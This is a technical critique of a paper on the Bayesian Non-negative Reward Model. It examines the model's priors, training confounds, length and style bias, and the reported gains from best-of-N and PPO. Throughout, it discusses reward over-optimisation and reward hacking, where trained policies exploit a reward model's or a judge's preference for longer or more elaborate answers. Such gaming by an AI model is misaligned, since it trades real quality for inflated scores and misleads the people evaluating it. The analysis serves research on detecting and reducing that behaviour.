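The KL term is zero when m = 1, 1.4 when m = 0.1 and 3.6 when m = 0.01, and it becomes infinite as m approaches zero. The prior therefore pulls the average activation of every factor towards 1 rather than 0. This happens even though small values are the most probable ones under an exponential distribution, because the KL term compares whole distributions, and one concentrated near zero differs greatly from one with an average of 1.

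A gamma prior with a shape of 0.1 and a rate of 1 would pull the average towards 0.1 instead. That prior would suit the argument for sparsity better, though an exact zero would still have an infinite penalty. Code that uses ReLU with these KL terms needs a small minimum value to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.

With η at 10⁻⁵, the pull is weak in either direction. Lowering one average from 1 to 0.1 adds only 0.000014 to the loss. Over 10,000 pairs, the sparse prior in the earlier example imposed a penalty of 15 points per unit of weight, more than the 10 needed to remove a chance association. BNRM's prior imposes less than 0.1 points per unit over the same number of pairs.

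Duan and colleagues also varied η, and average accuracy across their four test sets was highest at 10⁻⁵ and lowest at 10⁻⁶. With 10⁻⁶, a BNRM built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it still reached 72.7 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 72.5 per cent in the main experiment and 64.5 per cent for the ordinary reward model. Making the prior ten times weaker hardly affected this result, so most of the improvement on RewardBench probably comes from something other than the prior.

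### How much randomness remains

The Bradley-Terry loss also discourages random spread in the activations. Because the loss curves upwards, a lead that varies between draws has a higher average loss than a fixed lead with the same mean. Suppose a single factor gives the chosen answer an average lead of 1 point. With a shape of 2, the randomness in its activation adds about 0.027 to the average loss. Raising the shape to 20 cuts this to about 0.0004 and adds only 0.00002 to the KL penalty. Training therefore favours almost fixed activations for influential factors.

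A factor that contributes only 0.03 points, by contrast, can keep a substantial spread. Its randomness adds about 0.00002 to the loss, and removing it would raise the KL terms by roughly as much. But the spread of one such factor hardly affects the score, and independent variation in many factors partly averages out. Suppose 100 factors are active, with an average activation of 0.5, an average weight of 0.03 and a shape of 2 for both. The score then averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

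### Details the paper leaves unclear

Step 3 of the algorithm in the appendix divides by exp(Γ(1 + 1/k)), not by Γ(1 + 1/k) as described above. The formula was probably meant to be exp(ln Γ(1 + 1/k)), which equals Γ(1 + 1/k), because software libraries usually provide the logarithm of the gamma function. Using the formula as written would matter little, since the average activation would be about 0.37 times a for every shape above 1, and the first network could compensate by producing larger outputs.

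The direction of the KL terms matters more, because KL divergence is not symmetric. In the main text, these terms measure the divergence of the Weibull distribution from the gamma prior, the usual direction for variational inference. The algorithm uses the reverse direction. For a factor with shape 2 and scale 0.01, the KL term is 4 in the usual direction and about 20,000 in the reverse. Multiplying by η reduces these to 0.00004 and 0.2. If 1,000 factors had such small scales, the reversed terms would add 200 to a loss that is otherwise usually below 1.

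Duan and colleagues report factors with global weights close to zero, which would incur an extremely large penalty in the reversed direction, so the main text is probably right. The reversed order may come from the name of a function in the algorithm, KL_GamWei.

The paper also doesn't specify how the trained model scores answers during PPO or best-of-N selection. The head could draw new random values each time, or it could use the average, which is

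average score = Σ aᵢwᵢ + ReLU(b)

where wᵢ is the average of global weight i. Anyone who needs to know which of these applies has to consult the code that Duan and colleagues released.

Using random reward draws instead of the fixed score in PPO would make training noisier without changing the policy's objective, which depends on the average reward for each answer. The draws have the same average as the fixed score, so sampling would not make the policy more cautious.

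In best-of-N, sampling each answer's score could favour uncertain answers. Suppose 16 answers have the same average score, but only one answer's score varies. If that score is equally likely to be above or below the average, best-of-N will select that answer about half the time instead of one time in 16. Using the average scores would avoid this.

The Laplace approximation and AdvPO both subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the reward, but Duan and colleagues describe no such penalty for BNRM in either procedure. They argue instead that the Bayesian treatment keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about noisy choices during training. If they are right, the policy benefits only through the averages that the model has learned.

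### Which parts are Bayesian

BNRM assigns probability distributions to only two sets of quantities, the activations θ and the global weights Φ. Duan and colleagues associate the spread of θ with aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of Φ with epistemic uncertainty. The language model and the small networks that produce the activations have fixed weights after training, so BNRM can't represent uncertainty about whether these networks have processed an unusual answer correctly.

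If a policy writes an answer unlike anything in the preference data, the Laplace approximation would probably give it a high uncertainty. BNRM may not, because its second network calculates a shape from the hidden state, and training doesn't require that shape to indicate more spread for unfamiliar answers. The uncertainty in Φ increases the spread when activations are larger, but an unfamiliar answer need not have large activations.

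The non-negative part consists of the ReLU operations and the Weibull distributions. It does not require Bayesian inference, and it does not by itself rule out a preference for length, as rewriting an ordinary linear reward showed.

If we remove both the random draws and the KL terms, the remaining score is

r = Σ ReLU(Wᵢ) · ReLU(vᵢ·z) + ReLU(b)

where Wᵢ is the learned input for global weight i and vᵢ is the corresponding row of the first network's matrix. This is an ordinary two-layer network with non-negative output weights. It can respond to combinations of features in ways that a linear head can't. For example, a factor can respond to length only when a hidden-state coordinate for complexity is also high, by setting a threshold that neither reaches alone.

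The new head is also much larger. The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 coordinates, so a linear head has 4,096 weights. BNRM's two networks each have 4,096 × 1,024 weights, or 8.4 million together. An improvement over an ordinary reward model could therefore come from the larger head, the non-negative constraint, the random draws or the priors. Separating these explanations would require comparing BNRM with an ordinary two-layer head of the same size.

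The size of the head matters especially for the 8-billion-parameter BNRM. Duan and colleagues call its training full fine-tuning, but they write in their appendix that they updated only the "value head". If so, the language model did not change, and the sparse factors could only reorganise information already in its hidden states.

### The cost of the extra layer

BNRM needs little extra compute because the language model still does most of the computation. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the head adds 8.4 million weights, about a thousandth of the total. Duan and colleagues compared training times on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs.

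| Language model | Ordinary reward model | BNRM | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 3.88 hours | 4.18 hours | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.70 hours | 11.86 hours | 1.3% |

Unlike an ensemble of separate reward models, BNRM scores an answer in one pass through a single language model, whether the head uses a random draw or the average.

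## What does the evidence on the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model show?

BNRM predicts people's choices more accurately than an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. The evidence that it relies less on length and style is much weaker. Its scores correlate less with length, but when the wrong answer is longer and more heavily formatted, BNRM still prefers it almost two-thirds of the time. Duan and colleagues report two large gains for policies trained with BNRM, but a mismatch in how they averaged the benchmarks accounts for more than a third of one gain and nearly all of the other.

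### Accuracy on preference pairs

In the main experiments, Duan and colleagues trained reward models from two small Google language models, Gemma-2B-it and the newer Gemma-2-2B-it. They used 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, which covers many kinds of conversation. They compared BNRM with several alternatives, including the average of three ordinary reward models, the InfoRM bottleneck, and GRM, which keeps training the network to predict text while it learns to score answers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

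| Reward model | Gemma-2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma-2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma-2-2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma-2-2B, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.5 | 68.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Average of three | 65.2 | 67.0 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| GRM | 66.8 | 70.8 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| InfoRM | 71.2 | 72.7 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| BNRM | 72.5 | 73.2 | 79.7 | 79.5 |

BNRM beat the ordinary reward model in all four settings, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 2.0 as the language model and the dataset improved. It also beat the three-model average every time, using little more computation than a single model.

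InfoRM did almost as well as BNRM. Averaged over the four settings, BNRM scored 4.8 points above the ordinary model and InfoRM 4.5. InfoRM was 1.2 points ahead of BNRM in the last of these settings, although Duan and colleagues write that BNRM consistently outperforms it. BNRM had a clearer advantage on 8,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback itself, where it beat InfoRM by 2 points on average.

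The gains were also uneven across RewardBench's categories. With Gemma-2B and 40,000 pairs, accuracy changed as follows:

| Category | Ordinary | InfoRM | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Difficult chat | 37.3 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Safety | 59.9 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Reasoning | 64.8 | 66.3 | 70.1 |

Safety accounts for about two thirds of BNRM's total gain. On difficult chat questions, BNRM still did worse than guessing.

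Duan and colleagues also built a larger BNRM by giving Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, already one of the best public reward models, the new head and training it for one epoch on Skywork preference pairs. Its RewardBench average rose from 92.5 to 93.6. But they compared it with the original model's published score, not with a version whose linear head had received the same extra training, so some of the 1.1-point gain may come from the extra epoch.

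### A higher learning rate

Duan and colleagues describe the training conditions for BNRM and its competitors as the same, but they list a learning rate of 0.00005 for BNRM and 0.00001 for the baselines. For the 8-billion-parameter models, BNRM's rate is ten times the baselines'. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, so a model with a higher rate can learn faster from the same data.

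The higher learning rate could explain most of BNRM's apparent sixfold advantage in training speed. BNRM passed 71.75 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half epochs. With 40,000 pairs and batches of 24, that is about 417 updates compared with 2,500. At five times the learning rate, 417 updates can move the weights about as far as 2,083 baseline updates.

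The same problem affects the tests with little training data. Duan and colleagues report that BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs scored as well on RewardBench as an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. Two epochs over 1,000 pairs are only about 83 updates, so an ordinary model with a low learning rate may hardly have changed. This would also explain why the gap between the two models widened as the dataset got smaller.

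The learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. With 400,000 pairs, the ordinary Gemma-2B model received ten times as many updates but still trailed BNRM by 4.9 points on the held-out pairs, compared with 5.4 points with the smaller training set. A different kind of head may need a different learning rate. Training the ordinary models at several rates would show how much of the difference remains, but the paper gives only one rate for them.

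### Reversed labels

Duan and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 25 per cent of the training pairs to imitate careless or contradictory annotators. These are the RewardBench results for models trained on 40,000 pairs.

| Reward model | Original labels | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Gemma-2B | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| BNRM, Gemma-2B | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary, Gemma-2-2B | 75.7 | 67.5 |
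| BNRM, Gemma-2-2B | 79.7 | 80.6 |

BNRM was more accurate than the ordinary model in both noisy settings, but it did not always lose less accuracy to the noise. On Gemma-2B, the reversed labels lowered BNRM's accuracy by 4.9 points and the ordinary model's by only 3.4. On Gemma-2-2B, BNRM's accuracy rose slightly. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so the rise suggests that results vary by at least a point or so from one run to the next.

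Results in the Reasoning category varied much more. With reversed labels, BNRM was 5.1 points worse than the ordinary model on Gemma-2B and 28.8 points better on Gemma-2-2B. Duan and colleagues describe Reasoning as an area where BNRM's gains under noise are especially large, but of these two models, that is true only of Gemma-2-2B.

They also tried noise rates from 10 to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, BNRM improved on the ordinary model by up to 16.7 per cent and came close to an ordinary model trained with 10 to 20 per cent noise. This result is useful for developers with poor labels, but it is weak evidence about length bias, because randomly reversed labels, unlike the errors of unsure annotators, don't favour long answers.

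### Length and style on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests BNRM's effect on length and style most directly, because in its Hard condition the wrong answer is always more elaborate than the correct one. Duan and colleagues trained Gemma-2B reward models on 40,000 pairs, with no labels for length or formatting. The first column below shows the correlation between score and length across the Hard answers. The last column shows the gap in accuracy between the Easy condition, where the correct answer is more elaborate in style, and the Hard condition.

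| Reward model | Correlation with length | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.488 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 33.6 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary with a margin | 0.454 | 74.9 | 60.7 | 34.9 | 40.0 |
| GRM with BNRM's head | 0.133 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| BNRM | 0.123 | 82.9 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 46.6 |

The second model's loss asks the chosen answer to lead by a set margin instead of merely scoring higher.

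Length accounts for 24 per cent of the variance in the ordinary model's scores, compared with 1.5 per cent in BNRM's. Duan and colleagues conclude that BNRM relies less on surface features such as length and formatting.

The accuracy figures don't support that conclusion. A reward model that stopped favouring elaborate answers would do better in the Hard condition and worse in the Easy one, where the bias had been helping it. BNRM improved by 2.7 points on Hard and 6.5 on Easy, so the gap widened from 42.8 points to 46.6. Percentages can distort differences near the top of the scale, but the gap also grew in log-odds, from 1.86 to 2.14. Adding BNRM's head to GRM also widened the gap, from 46.6 points to 48.3.

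With a Hard accuracy of 36.3 per cent, BNRM chose the wrong answer in 63.7 per cent of those comparisons. The best baseline, the model with a margin, scored just 1.4 points lower, at 34.9 per cent. In the Normal condition, where both answers have the same style, BNRM improved on the ordinary model by only 0.4 points.

The correlation can fall without any gain in accuracy because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose two reward models score four answers like this:

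| Prompt | Answer | Words | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct | 200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | Wrong | 400 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | Correct | 50 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Safety | Wrong | 100 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The second model adds 0.2 points to both safety answers, which happen to be short. This lowers the correlation between score and length from 0.47 to 0.12, almost exactly the change that Duan and colleagues found. But the longer, wrong answer to each prompt still scores 0.5 points higher, so a policy would have the same incentive to produce it.

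Something similar may have happened in BNRM, because its improvement on RM-Bench was also concentrated in Safety. Accuracy rose by 11.4 points in Safety and 3.0 in mathematics, but fell by 4.5 in code. Chat accuracy must have risen by about 2.7 points to give the overall average of 60.4. Safety therefore accounts for about 2.9 of the 3.1 points BNRM gained overall. An 11-point rise in Safety alone would also be enough to produce the 2.7-point rise in Hard accuracy.

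Some of BNRM's most heavily weighted factors respond to refusals. A bonus for refusing could help with dangerous requests and, because refusals are short, would also weaken the correlation between score and length. But it would not make the model better at rejecting a long, well-formatted, wrong solution to a math problem. Calculating the correlation separately for each prompt, or leaving out the safety prompts, would test whether refusals explain the weaker correlation.

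The evidence on formatting is even weaker. The Hard condition varies length and format together, and Duan and colleagues report no test in which two answers differ only in lists or bold type. They still present the Hard results as evidence of debiasing for both.

### Do the factors correct biases?

Duan and colleagues also looked inside BNRM for signs that the global weights correct mistakes. They compared each pair's activations with its final scores on RewardBench and describe two patterns:

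- In 1,936 pairs, or 64.9 per cent of the test set, the activations already favoured the chosen answer and the global weights increased its lead.
- In 761 pairs, or 25.5 per cent, the activations alone would have ranked the pair wrongly, and near-zero global weights suppressed the misleading factors.

If the model ranked all these pairs correctly, its accuracy would be at least 90.4 per cent. But the Gemma-2B BNRM that this part of the paper analyses averages 72.5 per cent on RewardBench and exceeds 90 per cent only on the easier chat questions. The counts may come from a different model or include pairs in which only some factors behaved this way.

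Even if the counts are right, they aren't evidence of debiasing. Training adjusts the activations and weights together, so there is no reason to expect the activations to rank answers well by themselves. An ordinary linear head would probably show the same effect. Adding up the coordinates of its hidden state without the weights might rank about half of the pairs wrongly, and restoring the weights would correct many of them.

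The examples don't connect the correction to length or style either. Duan and colleagues say the weights suppress factors 455, 189 and 890, which they call misleading, but they don't describe what these factors respond to. Two of their three examples of helpful factors (433, 491 and 238) are about presentation. Factor 491 is for numbered steps and lists, and factor 238 is for very short answers.

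### Do the same factors appear each time?

If the factors reflect real properties of answers, training BNRM again should produce similar ones. Duan and colleagues compared their main model with two repeat runs, one run with Gemma-2-2B-it and one with Skywork preference data. They report that BNRM recovers seven families of factors across all settings, but in their table only four families appear in all five models.

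| Family of factors | Models in which it appears |
|---|---|
| Shallow or incomplete answers | 5 |
| Step-by-step guidance and lists | 5 |
| Safety refusals | 5 |
| Compliance with unsafe requests | 5 |
| Repeated prompts and stray markers | 4 |
| Meaningless or chaotic output | 4 |
| Mathematical and concise problem-solving | 3 |

The most stable families are broad, which makes them easier to find again, and a single factor can belong to several of them. In one repeat run, factor 823 is listed under both safety refusals and compliance with unsafe requests. It adds to the score in either case, so by itself it can't distinguish a proper refusal from a dangerous answer. In the Gemma-2-2B model, factor 146 appears under shallow answers, lists and unsafe compliance. These factors don't seem to separate the properties their labels describe.

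A factor for lists and step-by-step guidance appeared in every run, which is the most informative result for style bias. Factor 491 was therefore not an accident of one run, and a developer who wanted to reduce the weight on this kind of presentation could expect to find such a factor.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Duan and colleagues claim in their ICML abstract that BNRM "substantially mitigates reward over-optimization". In one test of this, they used best-of-N sampling, with a public reward model based on Mistral-7B as the gold model in place of human judges. They sampled up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, selected the answer each proxy reward model rated highest, and scored those selections with the gold model.

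With Gemma-2-2B, every proxy's own score rose as the number of answers to choose from grew. Answers chosen with the ordinary reward model had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold-model scores, while those chosen with BNRM had the highest gold-model scores. This is evidence that optimising against BNRM raises the gold score more. The ordinary model's higher proxy scores are less informative, because the scale of a reward model's scores is partly arbitrary.

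As in the earlier experiments with gold models, any length bias in the gold model would count as quality. The risk is considerable here because the gold model, like the proxies, was trained on Unified-Feedback. If annotators there favoured long answers, both the gold model and the proxies could have learned that preference. BNRM was also the better predictor of held-out Unified-Feedback labels, so a gold model trained on such labels would probably give higher scores to the answers BNRM selected, regardless of any change in their length. Duan and colleagues don't report how long the selected answers were.

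The test was also fairly mild. Choosing from 405 answers allows a KL divergence of about 5, compared with about 8.4 for the 12,500 answers that Coste and colleagues drew in their ensemble experiments. The test would not have shown a decline in the gold score that starts at a higher KL divergence.

### Policies trained with PPO

Duan and colleagues then used the 8-billion-parameter BNRM to train two policies with PPO on 20,000 general instructions. One started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other from OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, which had been through less training. They report that average accuracy across eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following rose by 12.15 points for the first policy and 6.57 for the second.

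These gains compare averages over different sets of benchmarks. The eight scores listed for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training are:

83.93 + 77.21 + 72.83 + 72.31 + 66.50 + 64.52 + 70.12 + 32.64 = 540.06

The eight scores add up to 540.06, which gives an average of 67.51, but the paper's table lists 62.83. That matches the same model's average in the tests of DIR, which included a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench. The model scored 25.39 there, and (540.06 + 25.39)/9 is 62.83. BNRM's average of 74.98 covers only the eight listed benchmarks, so it leaves out the low ProcessBench score that reduces all the other averages.

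The next table recalculates every average over the same eight benchmarks. PoE, like ALBM, is an earlier correction for length.

| Reward used for PPO | Instruct, as published | Instruct, same eight | SFT, as published | SFT, same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| Public Skywork reward model | 63.3 | 67.5 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| PoE | 63.1 | 67.5 | 57.9 | 63.9 |
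| Fixed length penalty | 61.4 | 65.9 | 56.5 | 62.6 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 63.6 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 67.4 | 55.3 | 62.0 |
| BNRM | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.3 | 62.3 |

The gain for the Instruct policy falls from 12.15 points to 7.5, which is still the largest in its column. For the SFT policy, the gain falls from 6.57 points to 0.2, and BNRM drops from first place to fifth, slightly behind even the fixed length penalty, the crudest of these methods.

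TriviaQA and RACE account for 94 per cent of the remaining gain for the Instruct policy. Accuracy rose from 32.6 to 72.0 per cent on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, and from 66.5 to 83.3 per cent on RACE, which tests reading comprehension. On the other six benchmarks, scores rose by only 0.6 points on average, with gains in instruction-following and reasoning and small losses in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense.

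PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to have added enough factual knowledge to more than double the policy's TriviaQA score. Before PPO, the Instruct model did worse on both TriviaQA and RACE than the less thoroughly trained SFT model, probably because its answers were often correct but in a form the automatic scoring didn't accept. BNRM may therefore have changed how the policy presented its answers more than it changed the policy's factual knowledge.

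Shorter answers could be part of that change. The fixed length penalty also raised the Instruct policy's scores on these two benchmarks, by 14.6 points on TriviaQA and 12.4 on RACE, while lowering its scores on the other six. But this is only a hint, because Duan and colleagues report no answer lengths after PPO, and the SFT policy instead lost 3.5 points on RACE. The SFT policy's largest loss was on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where accuracy fell from 72.5 to 60.7 per cent.

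In the comparison with other reward models, nearly all the baseline scores are identical to those from the DIR experiments, so Duan and colleagues probably reused them instead of training new policies. The DIR experiments used a batch size of 128, while BNRM's used 16. With the same number of prompts, BNRM's policies would have received about eight times as many updates. Some of the difference on TriviaQA and RACE could come from the extra updates, or from small differences in how the two teams ran the benchmarks.

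### Judgements of the policies' answers

Benchmarks with fixed answers measure little of what people notice in a chatbot's style, so Duan and colleagues also cite results from Arena-Hard and from a human evaluation of 50 pairs of answers.

With only 50 pairs, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If there were no ties, one policy would have to win at least 33 of the 50 pairs for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A sample this size can detect a large difference in quality but not a moderate one.

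Arena-Hard allows many more comparisons, but its judge is a language model, so a higher win rate could mean that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their work on length inflation by reporting the average number of tokens beside every score. Without those averages, readers can't tell from BNRM's Arena-Hard results whether its policies gave better answers or just longer ones.

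Duan and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended training may lead to more varied and adaptive reward hacking than their experiments covered. They name multi-turn conversations, tool use and long tasks as settings that still need testing.

### Which part of BNRM helps?

The higher learning rate could also explain some of BNRM's gains, as could the larger head, the non-negativity, the random draws or the priors. The paper doesn't test the effect of removing each one separately. It varies only the strength of the priors, and weakening them tenfold hardly changed RewardBench accuracy.

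InfoRM provides some indirect evidence because its latent variables can be negative. Its average gain on RewardBench was nearly the same as the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model's, and it improved Safety accuracy almost as much, so non-negativity isn't necessary for most of that gain. The gain could come from a more flexible head or the noise during training, which both methods share.

A fair comparison between BNRM and an ordinary two-layer head would have to use the same learning rate for both. Restricting the ordinary head's output weights to non-negative values would then isolate the effect of non-negativity, and adding the random draws and then the priors would isolate the effect of each. Duan and colleagues list a baseline that freezes the language model and trains only a small head. It would have been a useful comparison for the 8-billion-parameter BNRM, but it doesn't appear in their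 main tables.

To test the claim about bias, researchers would also have to use each version to score matched pairs and to train policies with several random seeds, then measure the length, formatting and quality of the policies' answers.
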